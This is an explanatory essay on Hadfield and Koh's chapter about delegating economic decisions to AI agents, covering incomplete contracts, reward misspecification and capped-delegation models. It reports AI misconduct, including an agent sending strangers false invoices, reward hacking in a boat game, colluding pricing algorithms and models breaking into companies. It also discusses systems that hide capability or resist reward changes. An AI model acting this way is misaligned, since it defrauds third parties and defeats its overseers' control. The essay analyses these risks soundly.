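# Andrew Koh on AI agents acting for human principals: delegation and alignment

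## The chapter, its authors and the idea of an AI delegate

Gillian Hadfield and Andrew Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) is a book chapter on how markets, firms and the law may change as people hand economic decisions over to AI systems. Hadfield and Koh give the example of a single instruction telling an AI system to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, with an initial investment of $100,000. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed this task in *My new Turing test would see if AI can make $1 million* as a test of what an AI can do in the world rather than what it can say.

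The principal is the person or firm that gives the instruction and on whose behalf the AI agent acts. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out actions toward a goal with little step-by-step direction. Giving the instruction is an act of delegation because the principal sets an amount, a budget and a deadline, and gives the agent the authority to choose everything else, from the product to the wording of the adverts. Alignment is the match between what an AI agent actually pursues and what the relevant humans want. An agent that reached the million by selling counterfeit handbags would satisfy the instruction as written but be badly aligned with a principal who had an honest shop in mind.

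Training determines part of what the agent pursues before the principal gives it any instructions. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training such systems, a designer supplies a reward function, which is a rule that scores the system's behaviour. The training procedure then adjusts the system to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The principal usually played no part in choosing that rule.

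### The authors and the text

Gillian Hadfield is a scholar of law and economics, with a law degree and an economics doctorate from Stanford and a chair in AI alignment and governance at Johns Hopkins University. According to her website, she was a senior policy adviser to OpenAI from 2018 to 2023 and is now a part-time visiting researcher at Google. Koh is an economic theorist who trained at MIT. His curriculum vitae (Koh 2025) lists a dissertation on learning and games, a 2023 fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, and a paper with Sivakorn Sanguanmoo on how to regulate technologies whose effects are still uncertain. In September 2026, he published *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, a theory of delegation to AI, with Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris. By then his affiliations were Columbia and Google DeepMind.

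Hadfield and Koh wanted to stimulate research by economists, and they do this mostly by asking questions. The chapter contains no new theorems or data. They ask, for example, when a shopping agent should act and when it should check with its user, and whether an agent that once broke a contract, perhaps by accident, should stay on a blacklist for good. They discuss agents in markets first, then agents inside firms, then the legal institutions that both would need. They leave the effects on jobs and growth to other economists.

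Hadfield and Koh dated one version of the chapter 6 September 2025, the month of a conference on the subject that the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) held at Stanford, and a shorter revision 16 December 2025. In the September version they described a model by Annie Liang in which AI "clones" search for a partner on a person's behalf. Even though the clones can search an infinite population, they copy the person with small errors, so when a good match depends on enough traits, the person does better by meeting just two people face to face. By December Hadfield and Koh had cut this passage and much else, and they hedged more. They changed their view that new liability rules for AI agents would "likely be necessary" to say that such rules "may be necessary". They kept, word for word, the sentence that compares a reward function to an incomplete contract, which is an agreement that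 does not settle what should happen in every circumstance.

The chapter is number 5 of 16 in Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek's *The Economics of Transformative AI* (University of Chicago Press, 2026). A comment by the economist Kevin Bryan comes directly after it in the contents list at Chicago Reference. The NBER cites the chapter as Hadfield and Koh (2025).

### Aligned with whom?

Delegation recurs throughout the chapter, with different principals. When a company trains a model, the principal is the designer and the reward function serves as the contract. Hadfield and Koh conclude that AI agents are optimizers, but nobody can be sure what they are optimizing.

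A shopper who sends an AI agent to buy groceries or a laptop can't list their preferences over every possible basket, so the agent's choices will differ from the ones the shopper would have made. One result is a worse basket. Another is that if many agents err in the same direction, such as toward one marketplace, demand and prices no longer reflect what people want. This second effect vanishes if each shopper is small relative to the market and the errors are independent and average out to zero. Imperfectly aligned agents can even leave shoppers as a group better off. In a 2024 model by Yifan Dai and Koh, a gap between choices and preferences can lower the market price enough that consumers gain overall, even after subtracting their losses from bad choices.

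In negotiation, a principal may want an agent whose preferences differ from their own. Economists have known since Thomas Schelling's work of 1960 that it often helps to send someone less desperate to reach agreement. A principal who sends a human has to choose among the temperaments available, but could in theory choose an AI agent's reward function. Suppose a seller would accept as little as $80 for a machine and a buyer would pay up to $100. If the seller's agent rejects anything under $95 and the buyer's agent rejects anything over $85, no sale happens and the $20 of possible gain is lost, even though each agent does exactly what its principal designed it to do. Hadfield and Koh call the general danger a "race to the bottom".

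Inside a firm, the principal is the employer, and the long-standing problem is shirking. Most people dislike work, so employers pay for supervision. Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could "ostensibly" write reward functions that prevent shirking, which would make monitoring unnecessary. They later acknowledge that opaque and poorly aligned agents may be harder for people to control or coordinate with, and may find ways to cheat that humans cannot detect. The second passage is in tension with the first and seems the safer guide, because in the first they assume that designers can get the reward function right.

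In law, the principal is whoever must answer for what the agent does. One way to assign this liability is to require every AI agent that enters a contract to have a registered person or company behind it, liable for all of its actions. But courts rarely hold people liable for what they could neither foresee nor prevent, and the ordinary law of agency limits a principal's liability to acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. An instruction to make $1 million sets hardly any limits, so it is unclear whether it covers taking out a loan or signing a ten-year lease. The chapter's other option is legal personhood modelled on the corporation, under which the AI agent would hold assets in its own name and a court could seize them.

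One agent can have several of these principals at once and serve them unequally. For example, a shopping agent might steer purchases toward a marketplace owned by the company that trained it. The company benefits and the shopper overpays, so whether the agent is aligned depends on which principal is meant. An agent that is closely aligned with its principal can also harm other people. Hadfield and Koh cite laboratory studies, and a study of German petrol stations, in which independent pricing algorithms came to hold prices above the competitive level. This benefited the sellers who used the algorithms but left their customers paying more.

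### Why economists study delegation

Delegation is difficult when the agent has aims of its own, knows things the principal does not (hidden information), and takes steps the principal cannot watch (hidden action). If their aims matched, the principal could simply hand over the money, and a principal who could see everything could order the right action and check that it happened. A shop owner whose manager reports poor sales cannot tell whether the market is bad or the manager is lazy, and the manager has reasons to blame the market. Economists have spent decades on remedies, including pay that depends on results, limits on what the agent may do, and inspection.

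All three conditions plausibly hold for AI agents, though the conflict of aims has a different origin. An employee wants rest and money, while what an AI agent pursues comes from its training and instructions, and its designers may not know what that is. Bergemann and colleagues build their theory on close counterparts of the three conditions, namely unknown preferences, unknown capabilities and agents that act as well as report.

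Hadfield and Koh are wary of reusing the old models with "AI" in place of "employee". They think the evidence on AI behaviour is too thin and likely to go out of date as AI models change. They also point out that small differences between human and AI behaviour can grow large when many agents respond to one another.

### Broad tasks, and Bryan's objection

The chapter rests on the premise that developers want agents that accept increasingly general instructions and work on them for a long time. Hadfield and Koh cite OpenAI's five-stage scheme, in which agents work for several days on a user's behalf at stage 3 and AI systems function as entire organizations at stage 5. They write only that such agents "may" spread across the economy in the coming decade.

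Bryan, who teaches at the University of Toronto, accepts that the agents are real and improving fast. His objection is that they will affect the economy far less than they could. Bryan (2025), in *Agentic AI as a Social Phenomenon*, ranks the obstacles from easiest to hardest:

1. explaining to the agent what task one wants done;
2. making sure that it tries to do it;
3. whether it can succeed once it has to deal with other people and other agents;
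4. getting it the information and help it needs from humans and other AIs;
5. getting partners, vendors, customers and regulators to permit it to act.

Alignment falls under the first two. Bryan likens it to standard principal-agent economics with an added cost of "explaining what we want", then assumes it is solved for the sake of argument. So he does not dispute the delegation analogy, but argues that a perfectly aligned agent would still have to deal with everyone else.

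Bryan thinks the benefits of AI agents could trail the technical ability by many years. He gives the example of a farmer in 1885, who could have guessed that electricity would light the kitchen and that a motor vehicle would speed the trip to market. The bigger gains came later, from the tractor and the electric water pump. A tractor needed new ploughs, local dealers, mechanics, bigger farms, grain silos and even railway spurs before it paid off. Bryan expects AI agents to need similar changes. If two agents negotiate a 20,000-page supply contract, it is unclear who signs it and whether a person is liable for a document that no person can fully read. Employees may also hide what a new input is worth or lobby the agent for the sake of their careers.

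People now hand agents broad tasks. In September 2026, Bergemann and colleagues described AI systems that write and execute code, manage inboxes and place trades. The closest example to the chapter's instruction is *Make Me a Million-Bench*, a test by Andon Labs, a company that studies AI agents in commercial settings. In the test, AI agents think up businesses and run them for real customers. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 per business. Faisal reported in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026) that every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and email, and that no human could help.

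After those 77 hours, all fifteen businesses had lost money. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026), reported $698 in revenue from 12 sales, 11 of them by Claude's businesses, which lost an average of $203 each. Astra's businesses sold nothing but ranked first because they lost only $89 each. According to Andon Labs, Astra had calculated that doing nothing would be most profitable, a conclusion based more on pessimism than on data. A principal who mainly wanted to keep the $1,000 would have been fairly content with that result, but not one who wanted a business.

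The older GPT-6 Astra did far better in simulation, finishing a year of running a vending machine with $15,515 on average in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. Real customers are harder to win than simulated ones, roughly as one would expect from Bryan's third and fifth obstacles. But 77 hours is a very short time to earn back the cost of launching a shop, and we can learn little from it about the "few months" in Suleyman's instruction.

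Longer trials fit Bryan's ranking less well. In April 2026 Andon Labs put an agent built on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café, with a budget of $21,000 and orders to make a profit and work out the details itself. As Landymore described in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* (2026), it secured a permit for outdoor seating, opened accounts with wholesalers and advertised for staff. Outsiders were willing to deal with it, but it ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, bought canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used, and on some days forgot the bread. By mid-May it had spent over $16,000 against $5,700 in sales. Another agent, Luna, received $100,000, the same sum as in the chapter's example, and used it to lease a San Francisco shop, haggle with suppliers and hire people, according to *World's first AI store manager* (2026). A visitor that September found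 no customers and money going fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). These were all new, small businesses with no settled habits to rearrange, so they don't test Bryan's main claim, which is about established organizations.

Forgetting the bread is a failure of competence. Bottleneck Labs reports a different kind of failure in *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026). It gave seven models $300 and a computer each and told them to make as much money as possible. In 72 hours they earned nothing. One of them, Qwen 3.8, sent so many emails that the providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices for more than $12,000 for work it had not done, which Bottleneck Labs voided at once. The instruction to make money did not forbid billing for work that was never done, and few principals would think to add that rule.

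## The argument from incomplete contracts

Employment contracts seldom forbid staff to invoice strangers for work that nobody did, but something outside the contract stops nearly all employees from trying it. A reward function leaves similar gaps, and Hadfield and Koh conclude from this, in only two sentences, that nobody can be sure what an AI agent optimizes. The full argument comes from *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), which Gillian Hadfield wrote with the computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell. The chapter cites it by its publication date, 2019.

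### Why contracts and rewards have gaps

A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. Under such a contract, an agent who cared only about the reward would still do exactly what the principal wanted. Real contracts are far from complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but neither side meant the seller to deliver if a hurricane wiped out the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas.

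A reward function has the same job as the complete contract, since it attaches a value to each action in each state, and it falls short in the same way. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it earned in a boat-racing video game. The system scored highly by circling around the targets and never finished the race. This is reward misspecification, a gap between the reward function as written and what people value. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match the reasons for it with the reasons economists give for incomplete contracts:

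| Reason for the gap | In a contract | In a reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Unforeseen cases | Nobody thinks of the hurricane | Nobody thinks of the boat going in circles |
| Cost of drafting | A clause on a rare event costs more than it is worth | Covering a rare situation costs too much engineering time |
| Terms that nobody can apply | A court cannot verify what happened | No known training method can teach the system the distinction |
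| Planned revision | The parties expect to renegotiate once they know more | The designer expects to adjust the reward later |
| Planned completion by an outsider | The parties leave hard cases to a judge | The designer leaves hard cases to a third party |
| Strategy | One side hides a risk, because raising it would reveal a secret | The designer withholds data in training on purpose, or an advanced system hides information to protect its current reward |

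Unforeseen cases and drafting costs affect reward design in almost the same way as contracts, because they depend only on the limits of the writer. The parallel is weaker for planned revision, because renegotiating a contract needs the other side's consent, while a designer can normally retrain the system without it. The main risk is therefore the harm the system does before then. The parallel is weakest for strategic behavior, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that designers and machines do not bargain over the terms of a reward.

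They conclude that reward misspecification is "not an accident; it is routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They support this with an analogy and a handful of cases. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026), which builds on the idea, describes their paper as "mostly a conceptual framework", which seems fair. Their framework gives good reasons to expect gaps in any reward function for a broad task, but no way to tell how large or harmful the gaps in a particular system will be.

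### Measured and unmeasured work

The most practical lesson Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from economics is that, when an agent has several tasks, a strong reward for work the principal can measure may damage work the principal can't. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed this in 1991. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores will get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving. A garage that pays mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to invent faults. So it can be better to weaken or omit a reward, even when the result is easy to measure.

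AI designers often treat several tasks as one. An AI that fetches coffee must also avoid hurting anyone in the break room. A designer can reward a self-driving car for a fast, legal trip without a crash, but rewarding it for letting other drivers merge is much harder. A strong reward for speed could then lead the car to drive less courteously.

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a model of AI training. The quality of a task has N dimensions, the evaluation measures only K of them, and an agent divides a fixed budget of effort among all N. Let w be the weight that the principal puts on a dimension, r the reward for it, and λ the degree to which the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. The agent then acts as if a measured dimension had weight λr + (1 − λ)w and an unmeasured dimension had weight (1 − λ)w. So whenever λ is above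 zero and K is less than N, the unmeasured dimensions get too little effort.

Suppose a shopkeeping agent has 100 units of effort to divide between sales, which its score measures, and honest product descriptions, which it does not. The principal cares equally about both (w = 1), the reward for sales is also 1, and quality rises with the square root of effort. The best split is 50–50. With λ at 0.5, the agent's weights are 1 and 0.5, it splits its effort 80–20, and the principal loses about 5% of the possible value. With λ at 0.9, the split is 99–1 and the loss is 23%. Wang and Huang prove that some distortion is inevitable, but many principals would accept a 5% loss, so the size of λ matters. They suggest estimating it by comparing how an agent behaves with and without evaluation.

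If the designer shrinks the reward for sales toward zero, the split in this example moves back toward 50–50. This is like paying the teacher a flat salary, but it does less harm here, because a teacher on a flat salary might do less of everything, while the agent in the model always uses its whole budget. However, it works only because Wang and Huang assume that whatever the evaluation does not drive already follows the principal's own weights, which is a generous assumption about an AI system.

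Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as agents get more tools. Each tool adds at least one dimension of quality, and each pair of tools that interact adds another. If all pairs interact, ten tools add at least 55 dimensions and twenty tools at least 210. An evaluator who checks one dimension per tool would miss at least 82% of them with ten tools and 90% with twenty. Wang and Huang call this share, (N − K)/N, "contract incompleteness". This measure counts every dimension equally, however trivial, so a high figure need not mean a large loss.

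Another economic remedy for incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent. An owner bears all the consequences of a decision, including those that no contract mentions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest a partial counterpart for AI, such as rewarding a photo-tagging system for the social network's advertising revenue and good press as well as for its tags. The full counterpart would be to give the AI system the true human utility function, which nobody knows how to write down.

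### The boxes and the vase

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's main example comes from Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and earns a reward for each one. When it starts work, a vase of water stands in its path. Nothing in the reward function penalizes breaking the vase, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover would walk around the vase, even under a contract that pays per box and doesn't mention vases.

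The mover does so because her contract has implied terms as well as written ones. If she breaks the vase, she may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad name among other employers or feel ashamed. People are willing to sign incomplete contracts because both sides know in advance that law and social norms will fill the gaps. The same norms protect the mover, who need not finish the job if the employer locks her out.

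Adding a penalty for broken vases would not solve the general problem. The boxes might hold equipment that doctors urgently need for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the patients might consider the vase sacred and believe that breaking it would make them less likely to recover. The mover has to work out what the people around her would condemn in the particular situation.

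From this, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need to draw on norms from outside the reward function. An AI system would need to predict which actions a community would judge wrong in context and penalize those actions in its own decisions, much as guilt does for a person. They distinguish this from learning an individual's preferences, because norms are patterns in a group's behaviour. They also distinguish it from loading a list of values into the machine, which they think is as hopeless as writing a complete contract.

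The human case shows that norms are one way of filling gaps, but not that every robust solution needs them. A robot that stopped and asked about the vase would also have saved it, and Hadfield and Koh ask when agents should defer to people. The vase example is also easier now, because language models learn from so much human writing that a current one would very probably know that people dislike having their vases broken. Norms that are local, new or unwritten would be a harder test.

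Wynn, Satija and colleagues, including Hadfield, ran such a test in *Reading the Room* (2026). An AI newcomer answered difficult exam questions alongside two other AI agents, who shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule. One rule was to write more than 400 words, and another was to replace "because" with the made-up word "brimble". A newcomer that broke the rule got the reply "No response." The 48 rules were deliberately arbitrary so that no model could have learned them from its training data.

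Newcomers with only a memory of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule, even with help from a frontier model, and their accuracy stayed below 0.3. Adding a separate component for inferring norms helped a good deal, but unevenly across rules and models. When the other agents also had harmless quirks, newcomers copied these along with the rule, and kept doing so when Wynn and colleagues penalized the copying. Children also copy pointless actions, but less when they have reason to think the action isn't a norm.

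The newcomer was a small model, and a workplace that enforced silly rules only through silence would confuse many people. But in the models tested, general competence did not by itself bring the ability that the conjecture describes. *Building AI for the Democratic Matrix* (2026), by Hadfield, Trivedi and Hadfield-Menell, sets out a research programme on this ability and on institutions that would tell AI agents what the norms are. Norms and laws also have gaps, which people rely on courts to fill.

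### Who pays for the vase

Courts and employers can make a human mover pay for a broken vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield admit that such penalties are difficult to apply to an AI system, so someone else has to be held responsible. This raises the chapter's questions about liability. The law was still unsettled in August 2026, when Stan's *When a rogue AI agent hacks a company, who is liable?* (2026) found no clear answer after OpenAI and Anthropic models had broken into other companies.

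Hadfield and Koh propose registering every contracting agent to a person who answers for it, but that person may not be liable for harm that was unforeseeable. Even strict product liability, under which a manufacturer can owe damages without having been careless, has exceptions for customers' unforeseeable behaviour. Reward functions have gaps largely because nobody foresaw the cases they leave out. The registered person could therefore escape liability on the grounds that nobody foresaw the case, and the victim would get nothing. Lawmakers could rule out this defence, but people would then pay for accidents they could not have prevented, and many would presumably buy insurance or use fewer agents.

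The registered person may also have had little say in how the agent behaves. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", developers, platforms or advertisers who shape an agent while its user believes no one else controls it. A rule that makes the user liable for everything would free these parties from liability.

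Scope of authority raises the more basic question of whether agency law applies to AI agents at all. Deborah DeMott, who was responsible for the American Law Institute's 2006 restatement of agency law, thinks it does not. Mik explains in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) that DeMott regards such a system as "an instrumentality created by its developer and deployed by its user", and not as the legal agent of either. If she is right, users could hardly argue that their software had exceeded its authority, because a tool has none. The economic analogy could still hold, since a tool can have a badly specified reward.

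Software can also enforce limits that a contract only states. Riedl (2025), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argues that ordinary software engineering, especially the division of work between a client program and a server, can constrain an AI agent, arguably more strongly than the law constrains a human one. For example, a payment server could refuse every transfer above $500, whatever the agent requests. Formal models of delegation call this kind of limit a permitted set. Hadfield and Koh are less confident that users will have reliable technical means of control. A spending cap also would not have stopped the false invoices.

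Legal personhood would let victims sue the agent itself, but this helps them only if the agent has enough assets. An agent with $1,000 can't pay a $12,000 judgment, so lawmakers would probably have to require minimum capital or insurance. Seizing the agent's assets would compensate the victim but might not deter bad behaviour. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) argues that a contract is an incentive only if the agent's policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, can respond to it. Seizure would therefore change the agent's conduct only if the agent acts to keep its money.

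### Where the analogy strains

Human agents have interests before anyone hires them, and a principal has to pay them to put those interests aside. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield raise the objection that an AI system has no such prior interests and should not conflict with the designer who sets its goal. They reply that the system works toward the reward as written, so any gap between that reward and human values creates a conflict in which each side does better by its own measure at the other's expense. They call ordinary systems in this position "weakly strategic". "Strongly strategic" systems, which they treated as speculative in 2018, would manipulate people or resist changes to their rewards.

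This reply establishes a conflict of interest, but "strategic" seems too strong for the robot with the boxes. The robot has no model of its designer and doesn't adjust its behavior to what the designer might do. Much of contract theory is about these adjustments, for example when an agent hides information because it knows how the principal would use it. Those results carry over only to AI systems that anticipate what people will do.

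Pay is a bigger difference between human workers and AI agents. A wage gives workers a reason to act differently without changing their preferences, while a reward in training changes the system itself. After training, the agent may work for a user without receiving any reward. Economists' models usually require an offer good enough for the agent to accept, but this requirement has no obvious counterpart for an AI system that cannot refuse the job. Something like pay might be needed again with strongly strategic systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that people might have to "buy out" such a system before it would accept a new reward.

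Principal-agent models may also be a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Most of them assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and is unsure only which one it took. The circling boat and the false invoices were harmful because nobody had thought of them. An economist can write a model in which the principal overlooks a disastrous action, but the disaster then follows directly from that assumption, and the model cannot show how likely such an oversight is. The models also rarely include an agent cleverer than its principal, they usually assume that someone can enforce the contract, and small changes in the set-up can greatly change their results. The rarity of catastrophes in this literature is therefore not reassuring. The incomplete-contract argument is less open to this criticism than most of the literature, because it starts from the premise that people fail to foresee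 things.

A last difficulty is that the analogy supports only part of Hadfield and Koh's own argument. A reward function can differ from what people value, and a trained agent can pursue something other than its reward function. The comparison with contracts explains only the first possibility. Their conclusion that nobody can be sure what AI agents are optimizing also depends on the second, for which they use different evidence. Developers cannot determine a network's goal by inspecting its hundreds of billions of parameters. And a model that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code recommended an assassin to a user with marital troubles. The training had not specified how to give marriage advice, but that omission does not explain why the model suggested murder.

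Hadfield and Koh suggest that designers could write rewards that prevent shirking. For this to work, the reward would have to capture what diligent work is, and the agent would have to end up pursuing it. They seem to have grown more cautious about this idea. In a passage on teamwork, they wrote in September 2025 that AI agents "can be designed with the goal of eliminating incentives to shirk", but in December they wrote only that "we might try" to do so.

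They are probably right that an AI agent has no taste for leisure, but it can leave work undone for other reasons. If the evaluator can't tell a thorough report from a superficial one, training doesn't push the agent to be thorough. When GPT-6.2 Astra judged that its businesses would do best by doing nothing, an owner who saw only the empty order book could not have known whether the agent had made a sensible forecast or neglected the work. The owner would have had to examine how the agent decided, which is the kind of monitoring that well-designed rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

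## What formal models of delegation show

A principal who cannot check how an AI agent decides can still restrict what it may do. Economists have studied such restrictions since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s. In even the simplest model, a good limit can make a badly biased agent worth using.

### An illustration: ordering stock

Suppose a shop owner lets an AI agent place the weekly stock order. The right order, θ, is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars. The agent learns θ before it orders, but the owner does not. If the agent orders a, the owner loses (a − θ)², so one large mistake is worse than several small ones that add up to the same amount. The agent prefers to order θ + b, where b is its bias, the distance between the action the agent prefers and the one its principal prefers.

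The owner could ignore the agent and order 0.5 every week, or give it full discretion. She could also set a cap, which is a simple kind of permitted set: the agent may choose any order up to the limit. Her average losses would be:

| Agent's bias | Full discretion | Best cap | Fixed order of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.040 | 0.029 (cap at 0.8) | 0.083 |
| 0.4 | 0.160 | 0.075 (cap at 0.6) | 0.083 |

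An agent with a bias of 0.2 reaches the cap of 0.8 whenever θ is above 0.6. In those weeks it orders 0.8. This is the best single order for that range because it is the midpoint between 0.6 and 1. The same reasoning gives a best cap of 1 − b for any bias b up to 0.5.

With a bias of 0.4, giving the agent full discretion is almost twice as bad for the owner as ignoring it. Capping the agent's orders is still slightly better than a fixed order, because the agent adjusts to demand in the slowest fifth of weeks. At a bias of 0.5, the best cap is 0.5, and the agent orders that amount every week, so the owner gains nothing by delegating.

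Herrmann, Chari and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion with a different method in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*. They prove that delegating every kind of decision to an agent requires near-perfect alignment. Delegating particular kinds can be rational with moderate misalignment, if the agent has a large enough advantage over its principal in what it knows or what it can do.

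### Unknown bias and unknown capability

Bergemann and colleagues give the fullest account of a principal who, unlike the shop owner, doesn't know her agent's bias. She also doesn't know its capability, meaning the actions it can take and the information it can obtain. She chooses a mechanism, which is a rule fixed in advance that sets the agent's permissions or rewards based on what it reports and does. A report can be anything she observes before setting the permissions, such as a test score, an interview or the record of a trial period.

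Because the agent acts after it reports, the mechanism has to secure honesty and obedience together. An agent that can't gain by misreporting alone or by disobeying alone might still gain by doing both.

The main general result is a revelation principle. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a simpler mechanism with the same outcome, in which the agent truthfully reports its preferences and capability, receives a recommended plan and follows it. The designer builds the agent's original strategy into the new mechanism, so lying or disobeying offers no gain that wasn't already available under the old one. This narrows the search for the best mechanism but doesn't guarantee that the best one is good.

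Tests help because capability is hard to fake. A more capable agent can pass every test that a less capable one can, but not the reverse. An agent that passes therefore has at least the capability the test requires, but one that fails may have it too. Whether the principal can use this information depends on how bias varies with capability.

Suppose the shop owner is equally likely to have either of two agents. One can place orders up to 0.8 and has a bias of 0.4, so the owner's ideal cap for it is 0.6. The other can place orders up to 1 and has a bias of 0.1, so its ideal cap is 0.9. The owner can offer the 0.9 cap to any agent that passes the harder test and set a cap of 0.6 otherwise. Only the more capable agent can pass, and it gains by doing so because it gets the looser cap. The owner's average loss is then 0.042, compared with 0.047 under the best single cap, which is about 0.71.

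With the biases swapped, the ideal caps become 0.8 for the less capable agent and 0.6 for the more capable one. Using these caps would punish the more capable agent for showing what it can do. The owner therefore does best by offering both agents the single cap of 0.71, and she gains nothing from testing them.

Bergemann and colleagues prove both results for a continuous range of capabilities. When bias falls as capability rises, the principal does as well as if she knew everything about the agent. When bias rises with capability, she does best by giving every agent the same set of permitted actions. If agents of middling capability are the most biased, she gives a middle group a common cap and gives a looser cap to agents that prove they are more capable.

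They regard the published safety policies of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which tie deployment to capability tests, as mechanisms of this kind. The policies match the model only loosely, since they mostly require more safeguards from the developer as capability rises, while the model concerns what the agent itself may do. The principal in the model also knows exactly how bias varies with capability, which developers don't know for real systems.

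A principal can also limit what an agent knows. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a designer who must decide which information to give an AI without knowing whether it is aligned. Information that helps an aligned AI do good also helps a misaligned one do harm, so the designer has to weigh the best case against the worst, for instance by how likely the AI is to be aligned.

### Average alignment and interpretability

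Capability tests do not measure bias directly. In another application, Bergemann and colleagues assume that every agent can take any action and that the principal knows only a probability distribution over the agent's bias. Its mean, b̄, measures average alignment. They use its variance, σ², to measure interpretability because studying a model's behaviour or internals narrows the principal's uncertainty. The best mechanism is a single cap at 1 − √(b̄² + σ²), provided no possible bias exceeds it.

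Average alignment and interpretability are substitutes in setting the cap, because the cap depends only on the sum b̄² + σ², the square of the agent's average bias plus the variance of that bias. An agent with a known bias of 0.3 gets a cap of 0.7. An agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.06 or 0.42 gets the same cap, because its lower average bias exactly offsets the uncertainty.

Better alignment and greater certainty about an agent's bias are complements in value, meaning that improving one makes improving the other worth more. Replacing an agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0 or 0.2 with one whose bias is certainly 0.1 reduces the principal's loss by about 0.007. Replacing an agent whose bias is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4 with one whose bias is certainly 0.3 reduces it by only 0.001. The principal gives a better-aligned agent more freedom, so certainty about that agent's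 bias prevents more loss.

If the average bias is high enough, the model implies that lower variance in bias harms the principal, because the cap already restrains the worst agents and she loses the chance of getting a good one. This result compares different agents, so it does not mean that inspecting a badly aligned model is a mistake. Learning a given agent's bias could never hurt her, because she could ignore the information.

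Whether a designer can impose a cap also affects which agent they should build. In a numerical example, a designer who can impose one accepts more uncertainty than a designer who must grant full discretion, in return for a lower average bias.

### What the results assume

The principal must commit to her rule. In the shop with the swapped biases, an owner who promised a cap of 0.71 would want to tighten it to 0.6 after learning that her agent was the capable, biased one. An agent that expected this would have a reason to hide its capability. Developers who revise their policies after seeing test results face the same difficulty.

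The agent must also have coherent preferences, meaning it chooses as if it were maximizing something. Bergemann and colleagues expect commercial pressure to push AI systems toward such preferences, but experiments are needed to measure how stable current models' preferences are.

In the general theory, the designer can attach any reward to any action at no cost, whereas an employer has to pay wages. Bergemann and colleagues prove that, among several agents with suitably different beliefs about one another, free rewards can bring about any outcome the agents are able to produce. They treat this as a benchmark, and it fits training better than deployment, where an agent may receive no reward at all. The results about caps rely on weaker assumptions, because a cap only permits or forbids actions.

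Even free rewards can depend only on what the designer can measure. She can obtain her ideal outcome if she can measure both the agent's action and the true state of the world, but rewards are useless if she can measure neither. Reward misspecification arises in the cases between these extremes.

The model is also static, although in practice a principal could change the rule as she watches the agent work. Bergemann and colleagues also find that when one AI oversees another, giving the overseer more power can help or harm the human, depending on how biased each AI is.

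### What imperfect buyers do to prices

When a shopping agent chooses badly, its owner gets a worse basket of goods, but the price distortion that Hadfield and Koh describe also affects people who do their own shopping. The size of the distortion depends on whether the agents' errors cancel out.

Suppose 10,000 people each want ten units of a good. If their agents make independent errors that average zero, with a standard deviation of 2 units, most of the errors cancel, and the total is typically off by about 200 units, or 0.2% of demand. If every agent buys exactly one unit too many, the total is off by 10,000 units, or 10%. The agents with the shared bias make smaller individual mistakes, so they serve their owners better at given prices, but they distort total demand fifty times as much.

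Shared errors are likely when many shoppers use the same few models. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) reports experiments in which AI shoppers favoured products in certain positions on the page, and the favoured position differed by model. When Google updated Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row, and market shares changed substantially even though customers' tastes had not.

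The usual theorem that competitive markets are efficient assumes that buyers choose what they themselves prefer. *Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier 2026) keeps the theorem for AI delegates only by counting the gap between the delegate's objective and the principal's welfare as a loss to the principal. But *Flexible Demand Manipulation* (Dai and Koh 2024), which studies persuasive advertising rather than AI shoppers, shows that distorted choices can help consumers when a seller has market power.

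In their example, consumers' willingness to pay for one unit is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and a monopolist has no production costs. It charges 0.5, sells to half the consumers and earns 0.25, while consumers gain 0.125 in total. If advertising raises the willingness to pay of everyone who values the good at between about 0.07 and 0.27 to exactly 0.27, the monopolist is willing to charge 0.27, because about 93% of consumers then buy and it earns as much as before. Consumers' total gain roughly doubles, before counting the cost of the advertising. The consumers swayed by the advertising pay more than the good is worth to them, and the other buyers pay less than it is worth to them.

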